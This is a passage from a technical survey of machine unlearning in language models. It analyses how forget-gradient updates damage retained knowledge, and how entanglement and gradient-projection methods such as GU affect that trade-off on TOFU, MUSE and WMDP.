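$$\langle g_f,g_r\rangle=\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|\cos\theta$$

To a first approximation, the forget step therefore does not affect a retained answer whose gradient is at right angles to the forget gradient, however sensitive that answer is to other changes. If the cosine between the two gradients is negative, the step improves the answer. The step damages the answer when the gradients are similar, and questions of the same form had similar gradients in Yoon and colleagues' unlearned models.

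In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the formula to predict which data an update will harm most. They recompute it at every step because both gradients change as the weights move. A model that has learned its training data almost perfectly has small gradients on all of it, and these grow as its answers become less certain. In one of their gradient-ascent runs on TOFU, the average probability of retained answers fell from 0.995 to 0.991 in the first 12 steps, then to 0.888 in the next 12. Gradients measured only before unlearning would not have predicted most of that drop.

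The same calculation explains why a retain term slows forgetting. Gradient difference moves the weights by $\eta(g_f-\lambda g_r)$, so the two losses change by

$$\Delta L_r\approx\eta\left(\langle g_f,g_r\rangle-\lambda\|g_r\|^2\right),\qquad \Delta L_f\approx\eta\left(\|g_f\|^2-\lambda\langle g_f,g_r\rangle\right)$$

A positive inner product raises the retain loss in the first expression and reduces the amount of forgetting in the second. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives the second result from a step of ordinary training on retained data. If the gradients are aligned, that step also lowers the forget loss and so restores some of what the model was supposed to forget. The paper also shows that a larger inner product always increases the minimum drop in retain performance for a given amount of forgetting.

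Changing the forget loss doesn't necessarily reduce the damage to retained answers. For a single example, the weighting in NPO shortens the gradient-ascent step without changing its direction. To first order, NPO therefore does the same damage as gradient ascent for the same amount of forgetting. Its advantage must come from slowing down once an answer is improbable and from weighting examples differently.

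### Why a larger forget set can put more pressure on the template

Xie and colleagues suspect that as the forget set grows, unlearning acts more on shared templates and less on target-specific content. They motivate their method with this idea but do not derive it. A simple calculation shows how it could happen. The lengths in the calculation are invented, and only the forget-set sizes of 2, 10 and 20 authors come from TOFU.

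Suppose that the gradient for each author is the sum of a template part $s$, which is the same for everyone, and an author-specific part $p_i$. The template part has squared length 1, each specific part has squared length 4, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. Unlearning $n$ authors at once uses the average of their gradients:

$$g_f=s+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \|g_f\|^2=1+\frac{4}{n}$$

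Averaging leaves the template part at full length because its vector is the same for every author. The specific parts point in different directions, so their average gets shorter as $n$ grows, with squared length $n\cdot 4/n^2=4/n$.

A retained author has the gradient $s+p_r$, with squared length 5. It overlaps with the forget gradient only through $s$, so the inner product is 1 for any number of forgotten authors, and the cosine is

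$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{5\,(1+4/n)}}$$

| Authors forgotten | Squared length of the specific part | Cosine with a retained author's gradient | Rise in retain loss per unit rise in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The last column shows the practical consequence. Each step raises the retained author's loss by $\eta$ in every row, but it raises the average loss on the forgotten authors by $5\eta$ when there is one and by only $1.2\eta$ when there are 20. Reaching the same level of forgetting with 20 authors therefore takes about four times as many steps and raises the retained author's loss about four times as much.

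A retain term can prevent the damage, but it slows forgetting. With 20 forgotten and 20 retained authors, setting $\lambda$ to 0.83 keeps the average loss on the retained authors constant, which amounts to removing the part of the update that overlaps with their average gradient. The forget loss then rises by $0.37\eta$ per step instead of $1.2\eta$.

Real gradients are less regular, and the ratio of 1 to 4 is not based on data. Two questions about birthplaces share more wording than a question about a birthplace and one about awards, and authors in the same genre may share more than wording. The mechanism requires only that some component is common to all the forget examples while the rest varies. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that rewording the forget questions in different ways protects retained authors, since varied wording leaves less of a shared component to build up.

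### Forgetting what the model never knew

Kim and colleagues measured these inner products in Llama-2-7B-chat. They were interested in deletion requests that don't match what a model has learned. Someone who asks a company to remove personal details can list them, but has no way of knowing which ones the model memorised. To reproduce this, Kim and colleagues chose 20 TOFU authors as targets and put 15 questions about each into three groups of five:

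- Memorised and requested: the model learned the answers, and the forget set contains them.
- Memorised but not requested: the model learned the answers, but the forget set leaves them out.
- Never seen but requested: the forget set contains the answers, but the model was never trained on them.

The model also learned all 20 questions about each of the other 180 authors, which served as the retain set. When the forget set contains equal numbers of memorised and never-seen examples, the predicted damage splits into two terms:

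$$\Delta L_r\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{memorised}},g_r\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{never seen}},g_r\rangle$$

The never-seen term was much larger than the memorised one throughout gradient ascent. By this measure, examples that the model had never learned caused most of the damage, although there was nothing in them for it to forget. The average probability of the correct answers points the same way:

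| Questions | Before unlearning | After 60 steps on memorised examples | After 60 steps on memorised and never-seen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorised but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the never-seen examples hardly improved forgetting of the memorised ones but lowered the probability of retained answers by a further 0.25. The effect on generated text was smaller, with ROUGE-L recall on retained authors ending at 0.64 without the never-seen examples and 0.61 with them.

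Kim and colleagues argue that the gradient for a memorised answer targets knowledge about a particular author, so it overlaps little with the retain gradient. A never-seen answer has no stored fact behind it, so in their account its gradient spreads over structure that retained answers also use. This is plausible, but gradient length could account for part of the result. An answer the model has never learned has a high loss and usually a long gradient from the first step, whereas an answer with probability 0.99 has almost no gradient. A longer gradient has a larger inner product with the retain gradient even at the same angle. Giving some examples a smaller weight can correct for length, but a problem of direction requires a different update.

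Surprisingly, the table also shows that unrequested facts about the target authors were damaged about as much as facts about the retained authors, whose names never appear in the forget set. The forget gradient also overlapped with the gradient for the unrequested facts about as much as with the one for the retain set. Sharing a subject with the forgotten facts therefore added almost nothing to the damage here. In terms of the illustration above, the specific part of each gradient seems to belong to a single fact rather than to everything the model knows about an author. TOFU may exaggerate this, because the model learns about its invented authors from separate question-and-answer pairs and is never trained on continuous text about them.

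In an experiment that concerns direction more closely, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of building a forget set without access to the training data. FreeRecall-QA consists of question-and-answer pairs that a language model recalls about each person. The RWKU-style set follows the RWKU benchmark's procedure of prompting the model for text about the target. Kim and colleagues' own method, CONFS, prompts the model to list what it recalls, turns each claim into short questions about single facts, and drops any answer the model does not reproduce consistently.

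| Forget set | Number of questions | Share of never-learned facts | Cosine between never-learned part and retain gradient | Measured rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeRecall-QA | 392 | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The cosine does not depend on vector length, and it ranks the three sets in the same order as the measured damage. Averaging over more examples cannot explain this order, because the RWKU-style set is ten times as large as FreeRecall-QA but has a much lower cosine. However, there are only three sets, and they differ in wording as well as in their share of never-learned facts.

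Unlearning also damages retained answers when the model has memorised every fact it is meant to forget. When Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 400 original TOFU questions, all of which the model had memorised, the probability of retained answers fell from 0.989 to 0.331. With the CONFS questions it fell only to 0.621, although forgetting was similar (the probability of the forgotten answers ended at 0.303 for TOFU and 0.372 for CONFS). NPO also did more damage with the original questions, leaving the probability of retained answers at 0.353, compared with 0.681 for CONFS.

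The shared template is a likely reason. Each CONFS question covers one fact, and the answer is often just a word such as "Dhaka", without the stock phrases that the original answers share with the retained ones. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the sets also differ in size and coverage.

### From gradients to shared internal structure

A layer of the model multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is a vector that describes how the loss responds to the layer's output. The inner product of a forget token's gradient and a retain token's gradient is then

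$$\langle \delta_f h_f^\top,\;\delta_r h_r^\top\rangle=(\delta_f\cdot\delta_r)\,(h_f\cdot h_r)$$

The overlap for whole answers is the sum of such products over all weight matrices and pairs of tokens. A pair contributes much only if both tokens produce similar activations and their losses respond to similar changes in the layer's output. Entanglement could cause collateral damage in this way. If the model represents two prompts by activations at right angles, their gradients do not overlap in that layer, even if the texts look alike. Studies of entanglement usually compare only the activations and leave out the other factor, how the losses respond to changes in the layer's output.

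Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, did this for image classifiers. They record the activations $\phi_i$ just before the final layer for every training image and compute an entanglement score:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\|\phi_i-\mu_r\|^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\|\phi_j-\mu_f\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

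Here $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the average activations for the retain set, the forget set and all the data together. The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. The score is high when both sets are widely spread around almost the same centre.

Zhao and colleagues varied the score by ranking the images by distance from the overall centre and taking forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images formed the least entangled set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the low-, medium- and high-entanglement sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then ran several unlearning methods on each set and rated the result by how closely its accuracy matched that of the retrained reference on the forget set, the retain set and new test images, with 1 being a perfect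 match.

Every method did worse on the highly entangled set, and this is the result that later work cites. It says less about collateral damage than it seems to, as a selection of the CIFAR-10 figures shows:

| Method | Rating, low entanglement | Rating, high entanglement | Retain accuracy (%), low entanglement | Retain accuracy (%), high entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
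| Further training on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.91 | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.94 | 0.80 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random wrong labels for the forget set | 0.77 | 0.44 | 95.4 | 91.9 |
| Wrong labels, changing only selected weights | 0.78 | 0.62 | 91.4 | 100.0 |

The rating is lower for the high set than for the low set even when the model is left unchanged. The retrained reference classifies 95 per cent of the forgotten images correctly in the low set but only 77 per cent in the high set, so an unchanged model is further from matching it in the high set. Gradient ascent with a retain term left retain accuracy almost intact in both sets, and its rating fell because it did not forget enough. Zhao and colleagues explain damage as the effect of a wrong label for one image spreading to retained images with similar activations, but only the method with random wrong labels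 clearly fits that explanation.

The forget sets also differ in memorisation, which Zhao and colleagues measure by how much more often models classify an image correctly if they trained on it. The average rises from 0.08 in the low-entanglement set to 0.39 in the high-entanglement set, and they show separately that highly memorised images are harder to unlearn with most methods. Their experiment is correlational, and it links entanglement more firmly to the difficulty of matching a retrained model than to the loss of retained knowledge.

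*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that damage from shared representations may be concentrated in a small group of retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, and tests those examples separately. Average accuracy could hide some of this damage.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) finds a stronger link between entanglement and collateral damage in image generators. It measures how well a model preserves other concepts after unlearning one such as "horse". Under one method, STEREO, the preservation score is 31.96 for "castle", which has a measured entanglement of 0.27, but 1.81 for "dog", which has an entanglement of 0.89. This is also a correlation, since dogs and castles differ in many ways besides entanglement.

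Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, come closer to a causal test because they change how a model learns facts. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B on biographical facts about invented people, such as who someone's father is, and varied only the text that stated the facts. Then they removed some of the facts by gradient ascent or by task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

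For the same amount of forgetting, unlearning did more harm when a paragraph of the training text mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. It did less harm when each fact had its own sentence or when the forget set consisted of whole paragraphs. Training on several paraphrases of the facts to keep also helped, but training on several paraphrases of the facts to forget made them harder to remove.

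The same unlearning method can therefore damage two models by different amounts, even if they store the same facts. A model may store facts in shared structure when they appear in the same paragraphs, but Wu and colleagues varied the text and the trade-off without controlling how entangled the facts were inside the model.

### Training models to be less entangled

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models with deliberately different degrees of separation between biology and everything else. Each model has 254 million parameters, and all six were trained on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles, which make up 3.7 per cent of the tokens, are the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment form a separate "adjacent" group for testing,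 and the remaining articles are the retain set.

They used selective gradient masking, a training method that other researchers had introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) for a different purpose. That paper reported a better trade-off than leaving biology articles out of the training data. The method refines *Gradient Routing* (2024), which confines a topic to a chosen part of the network so that developers can remove it. In one test with a 700-million-parameter model, Gradient Routing directed the gradients of 20 virology words to 80 units in each of eight layers. After removal and some retraining on virology, the loss was 0.182 higher on biology papers from WMDP but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

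Wybitul and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for biology, namely one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. During masked training, the method treats text in three ways:

- Biology text updates only the reserved part.
- For a random 10 per cent of other text, the method switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to do without it.
- The remaining 90 per cent of other text updates everything as usual.

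The six models were trained with masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their steps. The reserved part stayed in place afterwards. Its only purpose was to create models with different internal organisation, and the unlearning methods were given no information about it.

To check that this worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each text and compared the distributions of these averages for biology and non-biology. They used Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score and two standard measures of the distance between distributions. All three showed more separation with more masking. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent masking, so the six models fall into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other. As a control, the researchers compared two sets that masking treats alike, the retain set and the adjacent articles. These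 also moved apart, but three to four times less. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this happened because the adjacent articles contain biology that isn't labelled as biology.

Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on each model: weighted gradient ascent (WGA), weight divergence regularisation (WDR) and RMU. WGA is a form of gradient difference whose forget term concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. For every model and method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds each and kept the best trade-offs between forgetting and damage.

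They compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which makes a typical biology token about a third less probable. The retain cost is the rise in retain loss at that point:

| Method | Reduction in retain cost, least entangled models against most entangled | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | Models separate into the same two groups as in the entanglement measures |
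| RMU | about 4 times | Costs are very small for all models, and the model with 20 per cent masking does as well as the least entangled ones |
| WDR | about 1.3 times | Standard errors overlap |

Entanglement had an effect in the same direction for all three methods, but the WDR result would be weak evidence on its own. WDR's objective has no term for the forget set, so the method never follows a forget gradient. This may be why entanglement mattered less for WDR, though Wybitul and colleagues did not examine the reason.

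For adjacent topics, the benefit under WGA was again about fourfold. No method trained on adjacent articles during unlearning, so a retain term cannot explain this benefit. Under WDR, the models again ranked in the same order with overlapping errors, and under RMU there was no clear order. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to damage too small to tell the models apart.

Since the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the difference must come from the models. Entanglement is the most likely reason, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties too. An obvious candidate is where knowledge sits in the network. Masking concentrates biology knowledge in a few units of each layer, and an update might do less harm because its target is compact, regardless of how much structure the topics share. The models also had different losses before unlearning,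 so raising the loss by 0.4 may not remove the same amount of knowledge from each.

The sample of models is also small. The five seeds repeat the unlearning but not the original training, so the error bars do not include variation between models trained with the same amount of masking. The result fits the first-order account, but Wybitul and colleagues did not report inner products between the forget and retain gradients, so it is still an inference that separate activations lead to gradients with less overlap.

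Masking separated biology from other topics in ordinary encyclopaedia articles, where words, concepts and facts all differ between the two sets. This is the experiment's greatest limitation as evidence about data that look alike, because a model could keep biology in separate units and still process every TOFU question about a birthplace through the same units. The experiment did not vary how much a model relies on a shared template.

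## Is it enough to avoid the directions that retained data use?

Avoiding these directions usually reduces collateral damage, but it is not enough when the forget and retain prompts depend on the same directions. Retain-only projection removes every component of a forget update that lies along directions retained data use. When Zhou and colleagues added such a projection to existing methods on TOFU, extraction strength on retained answers improved in 66 of 72 settings, but forgetting weakened in 21. Their guarantee covers only small steps and the sampled retained data.

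The two-weight model from the previous section shows what the projection does. Its forget gradient was (3, 1) and its retain gradient (1, −2), with an inner product of 1. The retain gradient has squared length 5, so the projection subtracts one fifth of it:

$$(3,1)-\tfrac{1}{5}(1,-2)=(2.8,\,1.4)$$

To first order, a step along the new vector does not change the retain loss, because $2.8\cdot 1+1.4\cdot(-2)=0$. The step raises the forget loss by $9.8\eta$ instead of $10\eta$, so protecting the retained data reduces this increase by only 2% here.

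With a single retain gradient, the projection multiplies the rise in the forget loss by $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. This factor is 0.98 in the example, but it would be 0.29 at a cosine of 0.84, the value Kim and colleagues measured for the never-learned part of their most damaging forget set.

A real retain set supplies thousands of gradients instead of one. Some methods find the directions to protect by collecting activations on retained data before unlearning, while others compute gradients on that data during unlearning.

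### Directions from retained activations

The activation-based form comes from continual learning, where one network learns several tasks in turn and each new task tends to overwrite the earlier ones. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) let an image classifier learn a new task only through weight changes at right angles to the directions that earlier tasks use. In unlearning, the retained data take the place of the earlier tasks.

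The method relies on a layer's gradient for one token being $\delta h^\top$, so that every row is a multiple of the layer's input $h$. If every row of a weight change $\Delta W$ is perpendicular to some retained input $h_r$, then $\Delta W h_r=0$, and the layer's output for that input stays the same however large the change is. Saha and colleagues can therefore use higher learning rates than methods that store old gradients, because those gradients are valid only for small steps.

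For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run a sample of retained prompts through the model and place the layer's inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $R=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions at right angles to one another. Each has a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much of the retained inputs lies along it, and the largest comes first.
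3. Keep the smallest number $k$ of directions for which $\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2$ reaches a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the total. The sum of squares is the energy and $\epsilon$ is the energy threshold.
4. Put the kept directions into a matrix $M$ and replace each forget gradient $G$ by $G-GMM^\top$.

If the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, the total energy is $100+25+4+1=130$. A threshold of 0.95 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.99 keeps three. The forget update can still use the remaining directions, so retained inputs that lie partly along them are not fully protected. A higher threshold protects more but leaves fewer directions for forgetting.

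The threshold probably protects a shared template better than individual facts. A template affects the activations of every retained prompt, so it contributes much of the energy. A fact about one retained author affects only a few columns of $R$, so its directions may not be among those the threshold selects.

Xie and colleagues apply this procedure to a low-rank adapter, which makes exact protection harder. The adapter adds $BAh$ to a layer's output. The rows of the gradient for $A$ lie in the space of input activations, so the projection applies to them directly and keeps $Ah$ fixed for protected inputs. But $BAh$ still changes if $B$ does. The gradient for $B$ depends on $Ah$, which has only as many entries as the adapter's rank, so full protection would need a separate set of directions in that smaller space.

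### Keeping only the unused directions

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead select the directions that retained data hardly use. They insert a new square matrix $C$ into several middle layers of the model. $C$ starts as the identity matrix, which has no effect, and unlearning changes only $C$.

From the retained activations $R$ at that point, they compute $RR^\top$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$ and build a projector $N$ onto them. Every change to $C$ then has the form $\Delta C\,N$, and its effect on retained activations has an upper limit:

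$$\|\Delta C\,N R\|\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta C\,N\|$$

With their usual $\gamma$ of 0.01, the retained activations together change by at most a tenth of the size of the update. To forget, they find the change to each activation that would make the original answer more likely, then push the activation in the opposite direction. This objective is a squared error, so they can solve for the best $\Delta C$ without a training loop.

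On TOFU's smallest split, the method reduced Phi-1.5B's ROUGE-L score on the forgotten authors from 0.95 to 0.32, while its score on the retained authors fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. When Wang and colleagues removed only the projection, retained performance dropped substantially, so the projection seems responsible for the protection.

The forget score is lower than the retrained reference's 0.44, partly because the model's output is damaged. Asked for two books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model began "Two titles of students who are currently in transition to adults", where a retrained model would have named two plausible books.

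The projection protected retained behaviour less well on WMDP. Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 0.54 to 0.35, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 0.61 to 0.49. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which may not use all the directions the model needs to answer exam questions.

### Directions from current retain gradients

Zhou and colleagues use gradients instead of activations. Their method, Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), works with any unlearning method that computes a forget gradient. It starts from the fact that, to first order, a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged if and only if $\Delta\theta$ is at right angles to the gradient of each example's loss. It is then also at right angles to every linear combination of these gradients. These combinations form the retain-gradient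 subspace $T_r$.

The condition refers to each example because gradients can cancel when averaged. If one retained question has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0), their average is zero, but a step along (1, 0) still improves one answer and damages the other.

To satisfy the condition, GU splits the forget gradient into a part inside $T_r$ and a part at right angles to it, and discards the first. If the columns of $U$ now stand for retain gradients, the projector that keeps the second part is

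$$P_\perp=I-U\,(U^\top H U)^{-1}U^\top H$$

With $H=I$, this is the ordinary projection. GU instead takes $H$ from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each entry of the gradient by its typical recent size, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. The inner product $\langle u,v\rangle_H=u^\top Hv$ includes this rescaling. $H$ gives each weight its own factor but ignores correlations between weights, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation.

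The paper misstates the condition for this weighted inner product. For any optimizer, the first-order change in a loss is the ordinary inner product of its gradient and the step. The weighted inner product gives the same number only if the retain gradient is first multiplied by $H^{-1}$. The paper's main proposition omits this multiplication, and a remark after the proof incorrectly states that the weighted and ordinary versions of the condition allow the same steps.

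A step that satisfies the unconverted condition generally still changes the retain loss. For example, if the retain gradient is (1, −2) and $H$ weights the two entries by 1 and 4, the step (8, 1) satisfies the condition, since $1\cdot 8+4\cdot(-2)\cdot 1=0$, but it changes the retain loss by $8-2=6$ times the step size. The paper's later guarantees avoid this problem by using converted gradients.

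The choice of $H$ also matters less in practice than the projection itself. In a test with SimNPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, extraction strength on forgotten answers was 0.39 without GU, 0.21 with the ordinary projection and 0.17 with Adam's weighting. On retained answers it was 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78, in the same order.

### What the guarantee covers

Among all steps of a given length that leave the retain loss unchanged to first order, the projected forget gradient makes the fastest progress on forgetting. Zhou and colleagues prove this and also bound the damage that the first-order argument leaves out:

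$$L_r(\theta+\Delta\theta)\le L_r(\theta)+\frac{K}{2}\,\rho^2\,\|P_\perp g_f\|_H^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the step size and $K$ limits how quickly the retain gradient can change as the weights move. The last term is the second-order drift, which arises because the retain gradient at the end of a step differs from the one the projection used. Halving the step size divides the bound for one step by four, but covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, so the total bound only halves.

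A retain term can make up for the drift. GU's full update adds an ordinary training step on retained data, and the paper proves that the retain loss then falls if $\rho$ is small enough.

The guarantee assumes that the method uses the whole subspace $T_r$. In practice, GU keeps a small number of directions for each weight matrix and occasionally adds more as it draws new batches of retained data. The guarantee therefore does not cover retained examples whose gradients point in directions that no batch has supplied. Each new direction also comes from the average loss over a batch, so opposite effects on individual examples can still cancel. GU applies the projection only in the last few blocks of the model and the output layers.

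GU gets these directions from the gradient of the KL divergence from the original model. This gradient is zero until the model changes, because the divergence starts at its minimum. GU therefore has no directions to avoid at the first step, and its protection begins only after the model's behaviour has started to drift.

The number of directions seems to matter little. On the 1-billion-parameter model, runs with 1, 8 and 32 directions per weight matrix all ended with an extraction strength of 0.12 on forgotten answers and a model utility of 0.59 or 0.60. If one direction works about as well as 32, the benefit is unlikely to depend on covering the whole subspace of several thousand retained examples. GU added at most 3 per cent to the running time.

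GU also keeps some components that the strict condition would remove. Along certain protected directions, a forget step lowers the retain loss, so removing that component has no benefit. GU keeps a component if the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs along that direction, and limits these components to half the length of the projected gradient.

As printed, however, the rule seems to do the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues intend. In their notation, training lowers both the forget objective and the retain loss, so opposite signs mean that a step that lowers one raises the other. Either the formula has a sign error or GU leaves in part of the harm it is supposed to remove.

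According to Wang and colleagues, *GRU* (2025) also regulates gradient directions to limit interference between forgetting and retention. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) computes a separate gradient for each retained example and projects against all of these gradients. This is closer to the condition above, but Zhou and colleagues consider it resource-intensive for large language models.

### Gains and losses in tests

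Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and the three standard splits. The table shows extraction strength for five of the methods on the smallest model and the largest split, which requires forgetting 20 authors. Before unlearning, extraction strength was 0.65 on the answers to keep and 0.71 on the answers to forget. A model never trained on TOFU scores about 0.07 and 0.06, respectively.

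| Method | Retained answers, without GU | Retained answers, with GU | Forgotten answers, without GU | Forgotten answers, with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| WGA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UNDIAL | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CEU | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

SimNPO improved on both counts. Removing the shared part of the forget gradient can strengthen forgetting. One possible reason is that Adam rescales gradients, so a shorter gradient need not mean a shorter step, and more of each step can go towards what is specific to the target.

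The largest gains need more caution. UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. With GU, its retained score ended above the model's original 0.65. A perfect projection would only preserve the score, so training on the retained data must have contributed. CEU uses a cross-entropy objective. Without GU, it removed almost all knowledge of the retained authors and left model utility at zero. Preventing this collapse is useful, but a score of zero is easy to improve on.

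Gradient difference still performed poorly with the projection in place, with a retained score of 0.15. The model completely forgot the target data, but it also lost most of what it should have kept.

Model utility improved in 62 of the 72 settings and fell in 10. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21. In 29 settings, no measure, including one for privacy, got worse. When forgetting got worse, the change was usually small. Under WGA on the smallest split, for example, extraction strength on forgotten answers rose from 0.05 to 0.09 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.08 to 0.12 for the next larger one.

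On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books or news articles, the results for SimNPO resembled those on TOFU. Extraction strength on the forgotten books fell from 0.14 to 0.08, and ROUGE on retained questions rose from 0.51 to 0.60.

Forgetting weakened most clearly on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 45% of these questions and 58% of the MMLU questions correctly. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

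| Method | WMDP-cyber, without GU | WMDP-cyber, with GU | MMLU, without GU | MMLU, with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| CEU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Without GU, WGA reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions to chance, but it did so by leaving the model guessing on everything. With GU, the model kept almost all of its MMLU score but also most of its dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only about a third of the way from its original level to chance. We can't tell from these results whether WGA with GU could have removed more of that knowledge with a larger step size or longer training.

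CEU succeeded on TOFU but collapsed on WMDP in the same way as WGA, and GU made no difference to either WMDP score.

### What an unchanged average can hide

Protecting an average loss can fail even when the projection works as intended. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, found this in a method that reverses retain-only projection. They split the retain set into adjacent examples, which resemble the forget set, and remote ones. In a typical task, an image classifier trained on 20 broad classes must forget one subclass. Images from the other subclasses of the same broad class are adjacent, and all other retained images are remote.

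Their method has two phases:

- **Forgetting:** The first phase raises the forget loss under the constraint that the remote loss stays at its original value. A penalty enforces the constraint, and its weight adjusts itself according to how far the remote loss has moved. This phase leaves the adjacent examples out, because their gradients conflict with forgetting, and performance on them usually drops.
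- **Repair:** The second phase trains on the adjacent examples, after removing from each update the components along the forget gradient and the remote gradient. The projection thus protects what the first phase achieved while the model relearns its neighbours.

With an ordinary projection, the average forget loss stayed constant during the repair, as intended, but accuracy on the forgotten images rose steadily. Images that resembled the adjacent ones became easy to classify again, while the loss on the others increased enough to keep the average constant. For instance, four images that each have a loss of 3 could end up with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 5.9 and 5.9. The mean is still 3, but the model classifies two of the four correctly.

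Cheng and colleagues therefore add a penalty on changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the $N$ losses from before the repair as $a_1\le\dots\le a_N$ and the current ones as $b_1\le\dots\le b_N$, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance

$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In the example, this distance is 2.9 even though the mean has not moved. With the penalty, the losses kept nearly the same distribution as before the repair, and the forgotten images no longer reached a loss near zero.

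The same thing can happen to retained data when a projection protects only their average gradient. Rare question forms could get worse while common ones improve. Protecting many individual gradients reduces this risk but also removes more of the forget update.

### When both sets need the same directions

Projecting the forget update is useful only if enough of the update remains. Wang and colleagues point out that in the extreme case $NX_f=0$, where $X_f$ contains the activations on the forget set, no update their method permits can change those activations. Similarly, GU reduces a forget gradient to zero if it lies entirely inside $T_r$.

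Zhou and colleagues reply that the projection is not at fault, because in that case no small step can make progress on forgetting and leave every retained loss unchanged. That is correct, but few people need every retained loss to stay exactly constant. An update that achieves a lot of forgetting with barely noticeable damage elsewhere would often be worth making, and a strict projection rules it out.

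The invented gradients from the previous section show how the surviving part shrinks. With 20 authors to forget, the forget gradient there has squared length 1.2, of which 1 is template and 0.2 is specific. Suppose that the projection protects each of 180 retained authors. It then removes 98 per cent of the squared length of the template part, as one would want. What happens to the specific part depends on how much of it lies along directions that retained data also use, perhaps because a retained author comes from the same city or writes in the same genre:

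| Share of the specific part that retained data also use | Squared length left after projection | Template's share of what is left | Steps needed, compared with no projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 10% | 5 times as many |
| 50% | 0.12 | 18% | 10 times as many |
| 90% | 0.04 | 52% | 29 times as many |

In the first row, forgetting is slower but well aimed. In the last row, the projection has also removed 90 per cent of the specific part, and slightly more than half of the small remainder is template. Larger steps could restore the lost speed, but the second-order drift grows with the square of the step size.

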